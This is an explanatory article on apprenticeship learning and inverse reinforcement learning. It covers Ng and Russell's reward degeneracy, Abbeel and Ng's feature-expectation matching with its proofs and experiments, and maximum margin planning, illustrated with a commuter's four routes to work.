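# Apprenticeship learning and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with known features

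## Rewards, features and the inverse problem, as they stood in 2000

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives every situation a score, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects a high total. In IRL, the behaviour is known and the reward function must be inferred from it. In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) credit an older name for the idea, inverse optimal control, to Kalman in 1964 and the current name to Russell in 1998.

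Interest in the inverse problem is partly scientific. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give bee foraging and birdsong as examples of behaviour that researchers might explain by finding the reward behind it. Engineers are interested because there are tasks that people can do but cannot specify. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off a safe following distance, the distance to the kerb and to pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither believed he could confidently put numbers on those trade-offs. They reported that, in practice, engineers often adjust a reward by hand until the machine behaves as they want.

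Their alternative was to have an expert demonstrate the task to a learner, the algorithm that learns from the demonstrations. Someone has already listed the properties that the reward depends on, and only the numbers attached to them are missing. The maximum-entropy method that Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008 starts from the same kind of list. The assumptions behind the list are easiest to see in the problem as it stood in 2000, before either method existed.

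### A driver as a Markov decision process

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process, which Abbeel and Ng write as six items, (S, A, T, γ, D, R). In a model of a commuter's drive to work, S is the set of states, which are the places on the road network where the car can be. A is the set of actions, such as turning left or going straight on. T holds the transition probabilities, such as a 30% chance that a driver who joins the ring road at eight in the morning will next be in a traffic jam. D is the probability distribution of the starting state, and R is the reward function, which assigns a number to each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there.

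The remaining item, the discount factor γ, lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now.

A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy from the start produces a path of states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, whose discounted return is R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … Because traffic is uncertain, the same policy produces different paths on different days. The policy's value is the average return over these paths, and an optimal policy has the highest value of any policy.

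### The problem Ng and Russell posed

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell assumed that an observed policy was optimal and asked which reward functions R could have made it so, given the rest of the model.

For a finite number of states they found an exact answer. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides from Seoul National University, sets out the central steps. Relabel the actions so that the expert's choice in every state has the name a1. For each action a, let P_a be the matrix whose row for state s lists the probabilities of the next state after taking a in s. Write V for the column of values, one per state, that the expert's policy earns. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted average value of wherever the car goes next:

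V = R + γP_a1 V, and therefore V = (I − γP_a1)⁻¹ R.

Here I is the identity matrix. Each entry of the inverse matrix is the discounted number of times the driver can expect to visit one state when starting from a given state. Multiplying the inverse matrix by R adds up the reward over those visits.

Now suppose that the driver considers taking some other action a once, and then going back to the usual policy. The reward R(s) for the present state is the same either way, so it drops out of the comparison. All that matters is where each action leads. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when no such single departure helps, in any state, which means that P_a1 V is at least as large as P_a V in every entry. Substituting the expression for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

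(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

The "≥" applies to each entry separately, so there is one inequality for each state and each rejected action.

A road network with only two states, clear and jammed, shows how weak this condition can be. Suppose the back road always leads to the clear state, the main road always leads to the jam, and the driver always takes the back road. Multiplying out the matrices then reduces the condition to R(clear) ≥ R(jammed). Rewards of 1 and 0 respectively satisfy it, as do 100 and 0, or −3 and −8, so the driver's behaviour shows which state is preferred but not by how much.

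Rewards of 0 and 0 also satisfy the condition, as all-zero rewards do in any problem. If every entry of R is zero, the left side of the condition is a column of zeros, whatever matrices multiply R, and 0 ≥ 0 holds. Every policy is then optimal, because all policies earn the same reward. The same is true if the reward is 5 in every state.

Ng and Russell called this abundance of solutions degeneracy and treated it as the key issue in all three of their algorithms. They addressed it by adding a preference among the rewards that satisfy the inequalities. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains that they looked for a reward that makes the expert's action better than the next best action by as wide a gap as possible, with a penalty on the total size of the rewards that pushes the reward in most states to zero. The rewards also need a limit, because doubling every reward doubles the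 gap. The inequalities, the gap and the penalty all fit into a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. Ng and Russell offered this preference as a natural heuristic, but the driver's behaviour gives no evidence that the true reward is sparse or separates good actions sharply from bad ones.

Later work has made the ambiguity look deeper. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that in any environment, every policy is optimal under some reward function. If the policy is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state, some reward function makes it the only optimal policy. Such a reward depends on the action as well as the state, and penalises whatever the driver never does. So the claim that a driver is maximising some reward rules out no behaviour unless we restrict which rewards are allowed.

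How much the ambiguity matters depends on how the learned reward will be used. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some differences between candidate rewards, such as their overall scale, never change which policy is optimal, so an engineer can ignore them. Other differences do change the optimal policy, but perhaps only in states that the expert never visited. A learner can then reproduce every demonstration and still act wrongly in those states, and more demonstrations of the same behavior will not resolve the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that when the expert's choices are partly random, demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to an added constant.

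### Features, weights and the value of a policy

A table with one reward per state is also impractical for any real road network, and impossible when the state includes continuous quantities such as speed. For infinite state spaces Ng and Russell therefore restricted the reward to a weighted sum, and Abbeel and Ng built their method on the same form:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s).

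The φ's are the base features, which are measured properties of a state that a designer chooses before learning begins. One feature might equal 1 when the car has just hit another car and 0 otherwise, and another might equal 1 when the car is in the middle lane. The w's are the weights, which determine how much each feature adds to or subtracts from the reward. The learner therefore has to find k weights rather than a separate reward for every state. Abbeel and Ng keep every feature between 0 and 1 and limit the sum of the weights' absolute values to at most 1, so that no reward can exceed 1 in absolute value.

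This form has a consequence on which everything later depends. Start with the value of a policy and put the weighted sum in place of the reward:

value of π = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …]

= E[w·φ(s₀) + γw·φ(s₁) + γ²w·φ(s₂) + …]

= w·E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

= w·μ(π).

E is the average over the paths that π produces. The second line is substitution. In the third, the weights move outside the sum and the average because they are the same at every step and on every path. The brackets then contain the path's feature count, which is the total of each feature along the path, with later steps discounted. The average of this count over paths is the policy's feature expectation, μ(π), a list of k numbers.

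The weights w are now the learner's only unknown, and a policy's behaviour affects its value only through μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value under any weights, including the expert's true ones. The expert's feature expectations are easy to estimate without knowing the weights, by recording some trips and averaging their feature counts.

Ng and Russell's third algorithm, for the case where the learner sees only sample trajectories rather than the whole policy, relies on this linearity. It starts with a random policy and uses a linear program to find weights under which the expert outperforms that policy by the largest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the set of policies compared with the expert's, and repeats. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the procedure as not very practical or efficient,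 but an important first step. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng instead looked for a policy whose feature expectations match the expert's.

### Four routes to work

For example, a driver has four routes to work, and a designer has chosen two features: whether the route uses the main road, and whether it crosses the bridge. The learner watches 20 trips.

| Route | Main road | Bridge | Trips | Passes the school |
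|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 | no |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 9 | no |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |

Each trip is a single choice with a deterministic outcome, so discounting has no effect and a route's feature counts are the two feature values in its row. The driver used the main road on 9 + 1 = 10 of the 20 trips and crossed the bridge on 9 + 1 = 10, so the expert's feature expectations are (0.5, 0.5).

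Suppose the weights were 0.5 for the main road and −0.3 for the bridge. The four routes would then have rewards of 0.5, −0.3, 0.2 and 0, which average 0.1 over the 20 trips. Multiplying the weights by the feature expectations gives 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5, which is also 0.1, as the value identity requires.

The last column of the table is for the reader only. The school is not on the designer's list, and the learner has no representation of it.

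### What "known features" assumes

To say that the base features are known is to assume four things at once, and they can fail separately.

Each feature must be something the learner can compute from the state. "Uses the bridge" is easy to compute from a map. But Abbeel and Ng remark that the true reward in driving is perhaps "our personal happiness", which is very hard to write as a function of where the car is. A milder case from their own list of driving preferences is whether the car changes lanes too often, which can't be computed from its present position alone. The designer has to store the previous lane in the state or let features depend on the action as well, which their method permits.

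Features must be scaled correctly when the method limits their weights. Without a limit, dividing a feature by ten makes no difference, because multiplying its weight by ten restores the same reward. But if the designer codes the bridge as 0.1 instead of 1, and no weight may exceed 1 in size, then crossing the bridge can never change the reward by more than 0.1, however much the driver hates bridges. Scaling also matters whenever an algorithm measures the distance between two sets of feature expectations.

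The reward must be a weighted sum, so each feature contributes the same amount whatever the values of the others. In the example, the rewards of the four routes must be w₁, w₂, w₁ + w₂ and 0. These rewards cannot represent a driver who minds the bridge only when the main road feeds traffic onto it. The designer could fix this by adding a feature that equals 1 when a route includes both, but would have to think of it first. In 2004 Abbeel and Ng still listed non-linear rewards and automatic feature construction as important open problems.

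And the list must be complete. If the driver is avoiding the school, the true reward has a third term, and no weights on the other two features can stand in for it: a penalty on the main road also falls on route 1, and a penalty on the bridge also falls on route 2. Ng and Russell's work already made some allowance for a list that is too poor. According to the Brown University slides, their version for continuous states turns the optimality condition into a soft penalty, in case no weights can satisfy it. (All-zero weights always do, but they are of no use.)

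Abbeel and Ng consider the assumption "fairly unrestrictive" if the set of features is rich enough. In the extreme, a designer can supply one feature for every state-action pair, which makes any reward expressible. But the learner then has a separate unknown for every pair, which loses most of the benefit of using features. If the driver never visits a pair, trips to work can show at most that it was not attractive enough to draw the driver there, not how bad it is. For shorter lists, Abbeel and Ng guarantee that if the features capture the reward except for a leftover ε(s) in each state, their learner's shortfall against the expert grows at most in proportion to the largest leftover. This guarantee is reassuring when the leftover is small everywhere, but for a driver who cares a great deal about the school, the leftover is large on route 3.

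## 2004: Abbeel and Ng match feature expectations

Policies with the same feature expectations have the same value under any weights. Abbeel and Ng built their method on this fact, so it can succeed without finding the true weights.

### A near match is nearly as good

The learner can seldom match the expert exactly, because it sees only a sample of the expert's trips and has to stop computing at some point. Suppose instead that its policy, π̃, has feature expectations within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E. Distance here is the ordinary straight-line kind: square the gap in each feature, add the squares and take the square root. For any allowed weights w, the two policies' values then differ by at most ε:

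|w·μ(π̃) − w·μ_E| = |w·(μ(π̃) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ × ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ 1 × ε.

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The length of the weight vector, ‖w‖₂, is at most 1 because a vector's length never exceeds the sum of its entries' absolute values, and Abbeel and Ng limit that sum to 1 for w.

In the example of the four routes, the driver's feature expectations are (0.5, 0.5). A learner with feature expectations of (0.53, 0.46) is 0.05 away. Under weights of 0.5 for the main road and −0.3 for the bridge, the driver earns an average of 0.1 per trip and the learner earns 0.127, a difference of 0.027. No allowed weights give a difference larger than 0.05.

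The bound holds in both directions, so a learner that matches the expert closely can't do much better than the expert either. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, which compares the 2004 method with a later proposal for training AI systems by imitation, points out that the method also copies every quirk of the expert that a linear function of the features can measure. If the driver crosses the bridge too often out of habit, the learner will too. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee doesn't require the expert to be optimal, but it only ensures performance close to the expert's.

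### The max-margin algorithm

The algorithm finds a matching policy by alternating between choosing weights and planning. It needs the whole Markov decision process except the reward, plus a planner, which can be any reinforcement learning algorithm that finds the best policy for a given reward.

1. Pick any policy π(0) and compute its feature expectations μ(0).
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin t.
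3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for the reward w·φ(s), add it and its feature expectations to the set, and go back to step 2.

Written out, step 2 is the problem

maximise t, subject to w·μ_E ≥ w·μ(j) + t for every policy j found so far, and ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1.

This is close to Ng and Russell's third algorithm from 2000, which also compares the expert with a growing set of policies. The important change is the limit on the length of w, which turns the linear program into a somewhat harder quadratic program. With this limit, the largest margin t is the distance from the expert's feature expectations to the nearest point the learner can reach by blending the policies it has found. When t falls below ε, some blend has feature expectations within ε of the expert's, and the Cauchy–Schwarz argument applies to it.

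Abbeel and Ng note that a support vector machine solves the same problem. It separates two classes of points with the widest possible gap. Here one class contains only the expert's feature expectations, and the other contains those of the learner's policies. Arbital extends this comparison by treating the weights as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the learner. The planner then searches for behaviour that the classifier would label as the expert's. "Classifier" is arguably a better name than "reward", because the weights describe a remaining difference between expert and learner, which changes from round to round.

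Arbital also describes a video game in which the method fails. The human player sometimes collects a star, which the learner cannot do. The classifier may then use the star to identify human play. A learner that trains to collect stars could score very few points, even if it could have scored as well as the human. Abbeel and Ng exclude this case by assuming a planner that can optimise any reward built from the features, in the same environment as the expert.

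### Why the answer is a mixture

When the algorithm stops, for every allowed w, the set contains at least one policy that does as well as the expert to within ε. But that policy may be different for each w, and the learner doesn't know the true w. Abbeel and Ng suggest that either a designer look through the policies and pick an acceptable one, or the learner mix them.

To mix two policies, the learner picks one at random at the start of a trip and follows it to the end. If it picks π₁ with probability λ and π₂ otherwise, its feature expectations are λμ(π₁) + (1 − λ)μ(π₂), because averages are linear. Mixing can therefore reach any point between the feature expectations of the policies in the set. A second quadratic program finds the point closest to the expert's feature expectations and the probabilities that produce it. By Carathéodory's theorem, the mixture never needs more than k + 1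 policies, or three when there are two features.

Mixing is necessary because the planner's individual policies usually don't match the expert's feature expectations. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) describes the achievable feature expectations as a polytope, a many-sided solid whose corners come from deterministic policies. A planner that maximises a weighted sum of features can always find an optimal policy at a corner, but an expert whose behaviour varies from day to day usually has feature expectations somewhere inside. In the four-route example, the polytope is a square with one route at each corner and the driver at the centre. Each route is about 0.71 away from the driver, so no single route matches.

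The simplified version taught in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) is therefore risky. It stops at the same margin but returns only the single policy that matches best. On the four routes, the margin can be zero while that policy is still 0.71 from the driver, and the guarantee no longer applies to it.

A driver who flips a coin each morning is a strange thing to build. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, showed how to convert any mixture into one ordinary policy. For each policy j in the mixture, let x_j(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that it takes action a in state s. The new policy takes action a in state s with probability

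Σ_j λ_j x_j(s, a) ÷ Σ_b Σ_j λ_j x_j(s, b),

where b runs over all the actions. In other words, it chooses each action as often as the mixture does in that state. The new policy makes the same visits on average, so its feature expectations and value are the same. The individual trips can differ, though. Where two policies pass through the same junction, the new policy may follow the first policy up to it and the second one after it.

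Syed and colleagues got this from a linear program whose unknowns are the visit counts. Abbeel and Ng had suggested that approach in their conclusion and left it for future work. The single program solves the whole apprenticeship problem, and in Syed and colleagues' experiments it was up to a hundred times faster than an earlier iterative method.

### The projection method on the four routes

Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version that needs no quadratic program. Instead of comparing the expert with every earlier policy, the projection method keeps track of a single point, μ̄, which is the feature expectations of the current blend. Each round sets the weights to the remaining gap, w = μ_E − μ̄, and plans for those weights. It then moves μ̄ along the straight line towards the new policy's feature expectations, μ(i), as far as the point nearest the expert. The fraction of the line that it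 covers is

α = (μ(i) − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) ÷ ‖μ(i) − μ̄‖₂².

Suppose the learner starts by always taking route 4, which uses neither the main road nor the bridge. Its feature expectations are (0, 0), so the first weights are (0.5, 0.5) − (0, 0) = (0.5, 0.5). Under these weights, routes 1 and 2 earn 0.5 each, route 3 earns 1 and route 4 earns 0. The planner picks route 3, which has feature expectations (1, 1).

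The line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through the target. The formula gives α = (0.5 + 0.5) ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5, which moves μ̄ to (0.5, 0.5). The distance to the expert is now zero, so the algorithm stops after planning once. The resulting policy takes route 3 on half of all mornings and route 4 on the other half.

| Route | Driver's share of trips | Learner's share of trips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0% |
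| 2 | 45% | 0% |
| 3 | 5% | 50% |
| 4 | 5% | 50% |

The driver took routes 1 and 2 on 18 of the 20 trips, and the learner never takes either, yet it matches the driver exactly by the measure the guarantee uses. With weights of 0.5 and −0.3, for example, routes 3 and 4 earn 0.2 and 0, which average 0.1, the same as the driver's average. The averages are equal for any other weights on these two features, but not if the driver also minds passing the school, which is on route 3.

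The mixture depended partly on where the algorithm started. If the learner had begun with route 1, the first weights would have been (−0.5, 0.5), the planner would have picked route 2, and the final mixture would have been half route 1 and half route 2. That mixture is much closer to what the driver does, but the method has no criterion for preferring it.

The run also shows why the weights are a poor guide to what the driver wants. The only weights the learner planned with, (0.5, 0.5), reward the main road and the bridge equally, and they came entirely from starting at route 4. If those were the driver's true weights, an optimal driver would take route 3 every day. At the end, when the match is exact, the gap μ_E − μ̄ gives weights of (0, 0), under which every route is equally good. Abbeel and Ng state that the algorithm does not necessarily recover the true reward. Gammelli and colleagues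 present matching as the way around the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, because nobody has to decide which of the many possible rewards is the real one. That is reasonable if the only goal is to drive like the expert on the same roads, but the algorithm would be of little use to an engineer who wanted the reward itself, for instance to plan in a different city.

### How many rounds it takes

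The four routes need one round, but larger problems need more. Theorem 1 in the 2004 paper limits the number for both versions of the algorithm. When the expert's feature expectations are known, the algorithm stops after at most

n = O( k/((1−γ)²ε²) × log( k/((1−γ)ε) ) )

rounds, where O(·) means "up to a constant factor".

The proof uses a triangle whose corners are the current blend μ̄, the expert's μ_E, and the new policy's μ(i). The planner picks the policy whose feature expectations lie farthest in the direction from μ̄ to μ_E. Since the expert's feature expectations are achievable, μ(i) lies at least as far in that direction as μ_E does, so the angle at μ_E is at least 90 degrees. Let d be the distance from μ̄ to μ_E, and D the distance from μ_E to μ(i). If the angle is exactly 90 degrees, the distance from μ_E to the opposite side is dD/√(d² + D²), and a wider angle makes it shorter.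 Each round therefore multiplies the remaining distance by at most D/√(d² + D²), which is always less than 1. On the four routes, the angle was 180 degrees, so the opposite side passed through μ_E.

Each feature expectation lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so no two points are more than √k/(1−γ) apart. Putting this in for D, and ε for d, gives the slowest possible progress before the algorithm stops: each round multiplies the distance by at most √k/√(k + (1−γ)²ε²). The starting distance is also at most √k/(1−γ). The theorem follows by counting how many such reductions bring it down to ε. (One lemma in the 2004 paper prints k in the place of √k, which would make the count grow with k² instead of k. Ambainis and Lim (2025), in *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning*, go through the proof step by step with √k.)

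The bound is very loose. For 64 features and a scaled error, (1−γ)ε, of 0.1, it is about 56,000 rounds, whereas Abbeel and Ng ran their driving experiments for 30 rounds.

Zahavy and colleagues later showed that the projection method is a case of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, published in 1956 for minimising a convex function over a region. Here the function is half the squared distance to the expert, and the planner finds the best corner. They note that, despite the projection method's name, the main advantage of Frank–Wolfe is that it avoids projecting onto the region, which would be infeasible with up to |A|^|S| corners. The known analysis of Frank–Wolfe tightens the bound in Theorem 1 by removing the logarithm, which reduces the count in the example to about 26,000.

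The plain method can only reduce the weight of an unhelpful early policy by adding others to the blend. Zahavy and colleagues improve on this further by allowing "away steps", which directly take weight off the policy that is pulling the blend in the wrong direction. With away steps, the number of rounds grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε², at a rate that depends on the shape of the polytope. On a 5×5 grid and a simulated three-lane highway, averaged over 10 runs each, the version with away steps got closer to the expert than the plain method in the same number of rounds.

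All these results depend on the planner. Ambainis and Lim allow its policy to fall short of the best one by up to ε_RL, which changes ε² in their bound to ε² − ε_RL. The planner's error must therefore be smaller than the square of the learner's target error, for instance below 0.01 to reach a distance of 0.1. This is hard for approximate planners to achieve on large problems.

### How many demonstrations it takes

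In practice the learner estimates μ_E by averaging over recorded trips. Each trip may go on indefinitely, but later steps count less and less, so Abbeel and Ng cut it off once the remainder is negligible. With γ = 0.99 and a scaled error of 0.1, the cutoff comes after about 230 steps.

Theorem 2 gives a number of trips that is sufficient. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's value is no more than ε below the expert's, under any allowed weights, if the number of trajectories m satisfies

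m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ).

The proof allots half of the error to the algorithm, which runs until it is within ε/2 of the estimate, and half to sampling. It bounds the sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, which shows that the chance of an average of independent measurements straying from its expected value by more than τ falls exponentially as the number of measurements grows. If all k features are within ε/(2√k) of their true values, the whole vector is within ε/2. Adding up the k chances of failure and requiring the total to be at most δ gives the formula.

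For 64 features, a scaled error of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 12,800 × log(2,560), or about 100,000 trajectories. A commuter who drove to work every day would need more than 270 years to provide them. But the formula doesn't depend on the number of states, so a road network with ten times as many junctions requires no more demonstrations, as long as the number of features stays the same.

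The figure of 100,000 is partly due to how the proof measures error. Because the absolute weights sum to at most 1, an error of ε/2 in every feature can change the value by at most ε/2, so estimating each feature √k times more precisely is unnecessary. Redoing the calculation without that extra precision removes the factor of k and leaves about 1,600 trajectories. The rest of the slack is harder to quantify. Hoeffding's inequality allows for features that vary across their whole range from one trajectory to the next, which few real features do, and the theorem has to cover every possible reward, while an experiment tests only a few.

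In practice, far fewer demonstrations were enough. Abbeel and Ng used a single two-minute recording for each driving style. In 2008, Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues used a few demonstrated trajectories to set the trade-offs between costs in planning a robotic car's path through a parking lot (*Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*).

### The gridworld experiments

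Abbeel and Ng first tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells. The agent could try to move in any of four directions, but 30% of the time the action failed and it moved at random. They divided the grid into 64 square regions of 16 by 16 cells and gave the learner one feature per region, equal to 1 when the agent was inside it. Each region had a 10% chance of carrying a positive reward, so about six did on average. The expert followed the optimal policy.

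When the expert's feature expectations were known exactly, the max-margin and projection versions approached them at similar speeds over 40 runs. The projection version was slightly faster and is also easier to program.

A second experiment varied the number of demonstrations and compared the method with three simple ways of copying actions. The first repeats the expert's action in each cell where it was demonstrated and acts at random elsewhere. In each of the 64 regions, the second chooses actions in the same proportions as the expert, and the third always takes the expert's most common action. Apprenticeship learning came close to the expert's performance after a few trajectories, far fewer than the others needed. The cell-by-cell method performed well only when the demonstrations covered a large share of the 16,384 cells. The region-based methods beat it with few demonstrations but never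 reached the expert's level, because the best direction to move differs between cells in the same region.

The comparison somewhat favors apprenticeship learning. Abbeel and Ng scored it by the best policy in the set it produced, and only someone who knows the true reward can tell which policy that is. They also built the world so that the reward was a weighted sum of the 64 features on the list. The experiment is good evidence that a short list of the right features reduces the number of demonstrations needed, but it was not designed to test what happens when the features are wrong.

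In one variant, Abbeel and Ng gave the learner only the features of the regions that carried a reward, without revealing how large the rewards were. It then needed fewer expert trajectories. So the choice of features had supplied some of the information that the learner would otherwise have had to get from demonstrations.

### Five ways to drive

The second set of experiments used a simulated highway. The car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second (56 mph), faster than all the other traffic. It can steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Because it can't slow down, it sometimes has to leave the road to avoid a crash.

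There were 15 features. Five recorded where the car was: left lane, middle lane, right lane, or off the road to the left or right. The other ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in the same lane, rounded to whole car lengths, with zero meaning a collision. One of the authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" driver avoids collisions above all and prefers lanes further to the right. The "nasty" driver hits as many cars as possible. Two other drivers keep to the right-hand side. One leaves the road to avoid cars in the right lane, and the other drives off the road and comes back to hit them. The last driver stays in the middle lane and ignores other cars.

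Abbeel and Ng ran 30 rounds for each style, then picked a policy by inspection. The table gives some of their measurements. Every column except the last shows a share of driving time.

| Style | Collisions, expert | Collisions, learner | Right lane, expert | Right lane, learner | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.5983 | 0.6041 | −0.0767 |
| Nasty | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.4700 | 0.5759 | 0.2340 |
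| Right lane, nice | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.7058 | 0.7447 | −0.1056 |
| Right lane, nasty | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.2908 | 0.2666 | 0.1079 |
| Middle lane | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0094 |

Abbeel and Ng reported that the learner recognisably reproduced each style. They could not score it more exactly because nobody had written down a true reward for these styles. The match was closer for some styles than for others. The nasty expert, for example, spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learner 32%, although both were plainly trying to crash.

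The weights often make sense too, even though the theory guarantees nothing about them. In the last two rows, both experts spent 6% of their time in collisions, but one was trying to hit cars and the other didn't care whether it hit them. The learned weight on collisions is clearly positive for the first and almost zero for the second, whose largest weight by far, 0.8126, is on the middle lane. Here the weights seem to distinguish an aim from a side effect. But a person had picked out the corresponding policies by eye, so the weights are weak evidence that the method recovers motives in general.

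Picking a policy by eye also lets a person reject candidates for reasons that none of the 15 features measures, such as weaving between lanes. An automatic mixture would have used only the features. The method's success on the highway was therefore partly due to human judgement as well as feature matching.

### What the features have to supply

When the features don't quite capture the true reward, the learner's extra shortfall is at most proportional to ‖ε‖∞, the largest absolute value, over all states, of the part of the reward that the features miss. Abbeel and Ng call this a graceful degradation.

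The constant of proportionality is easy to work out. Over a whole trip, the leftovers add or subtract at most ‖ε‖∞/(1−γ) from any policy's value. In the worst case they lower the learner's value by that much and raise the expert's by the same amount. The total shortfall is then at most

ε + 2‖ε‖∞/(1−γ),

where the first ε is the matching error from before. With γ = 0.99, as in the gridworld, the leftover term is 200 times the largest leftover. A leftover of 0.01 per state could cost up to 2, on a scale where the best conceivable policy earns 100. That is tolerable, but a leftover of 0.5 could cost the whole 100, and the bound would then guarantee nothing.

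Using one feature per state-action pair would remove the leftover but greatly increase the number of trajectories given by the second theorem. The 128 by 128 grid with four actions would have 65,536 features, and the formula that gave 100,000 trajectories for 64 features would give about 190 million. As Syed and colleagues point out, the feature expectations would also become visit counts, so matching them would mean taking the same actions as the expert, equally often, in every state the expert visits. They write that the learner then "knows essentially nothing about which policies are better than others".

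A useful list of features must therefore be short but include everything that matters to the expert. Abbeel and Ng had no procedure for producing such a list. Their algorithm also can't detect when a list is too short, because its stopping test compares only the features on the list. In the example with four routes, the distance to the expert fell to zero even though the school was missing from the list.

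## 2006 to 2007: margins, games and the scale of the features

Feature matching produces a policy for the roads on which the expert drove, but builders of outdoor robots needed something that would also work on new terrain. A robot's perception software outputs features of the ground ahead, such as slope and vegetation, while its route planner needs a map of costs. Engineers had to decide by hand how many metres of road should cost as much as one metre of tall grass. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) proposed in *Maximum Margin Planning* to learn these costs from example routes, though the designer still had to supply the features.

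### A margin that grows with the error

Each example consists of a map, a start, a goal and the path a teacher took. A single set of weights has to work for all the maps, including ones the learner has not seen. Under those weights, the teacher's path should have a higher total reward than any other path on the same map, and the gap should be larger for worse paths. A loss L(y) measures how bad a path y is. The simplest version counts the map cells that y visits and the teacher's path does not, so if there are fifty such cells, the reward of y must be at least 50 lower than that of the teacher's path.

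Leaving out some scaling constants, the problem is

minimise ½‖w‖² + (C/n) Σ_i ζ_i, subject to w·f(y_i) + ζ_i ≥ w·f(y) + L_i(y) for every path y on map i.

Here f(y) is the feature count of a path, y_i is the teacher's path in example i, and n is the number of examples. The slack ζ_i is the amount by which example i misses its margin, and C sets how heavily a miss is penalized. Any such margin needs a limit on the weights, which the penalty on ‖w‖² provides. Zero weights no longer avoid all penalty, since all paths then tie and the slack has to cover the whole loss.

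There are too many paths to check every inequality, but the learner only needs to check the hardest one to satisfy on each map, which is the one for the path with the largest w·f(y) + L_i(y). Because the loss adds up cell by cell, finding that path is an ordinary planning problem. The learner adds a bonus of 1 to every cell off the teacher's path and runs the planner. If the teacher's path still scores highest, the margin holds. Otherwise, the learner raises the weights of features that the teacher's path has more of than the planner's path, lowers the weights of those it has less of, shrinks all the weights slightly and plans again. After training, it drops the bonus.

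Any fast planner can perform this step, so the method can handle maps far too large for a general quadratic-programming solver. Ratliff and colleagues also considered a learner that works through a series of maps and sees the right path after each attempt. They proved that if some weights satisfy every margin, the learner's average loss per map falls towards zero.

In one experiment they sorted the pixels of a satellite image into five colour classes and gave the learner a single example path. In a different part of the image, the learner's route kept to the roads if the example had followed a road, and stayed under the trees if the example had done that. In a second experiment, with laser scans from a helicopter, they also trained a classifier to predict the teacher's next move from local features. It typically predicted 70–85% of single moves correctly, but the routes it produced were poor.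 A trainer also labelled regions by hand as low, medium or high cost. The resulting cost maps looked right, but the routes were clearly worse than those of maximum margin planning. Small errors in a cost map can evidently divert a whole route, and a method that runs the planner during training may be able to correct them.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues point out in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* that the margin-based method has significant drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. They add that this happens often, either because people are imperfect or because the model leaves out something they respond to.

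The driver with four routes is such a case. Each of the 20 trips is an example, with a loss of 1 for any route other than the one taken that day. Zero weights make all the routes tie, so every trip needs a slack of 1. Weights of 0.5 for the main road and −0.5 for the bridge make route 1 the best. Trips on route 1 need a slack of only 0.5, but trips on route 2 need 2 and the other two trips need 1.5 each, so the average rises to 1.275. Any other nonzero weights also push the average above 1, so maximum margin planning returns zero weights.

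Slack helps with occasional mistakes. If the driver had taken route 1 on 19 days and route 2 once, weights of 1 and −1 would cut the average slack to 0.15. But the driver actually splits the trips evenly between two opposite routes, and no weighted sum of these two features ranks both routes above the other two.

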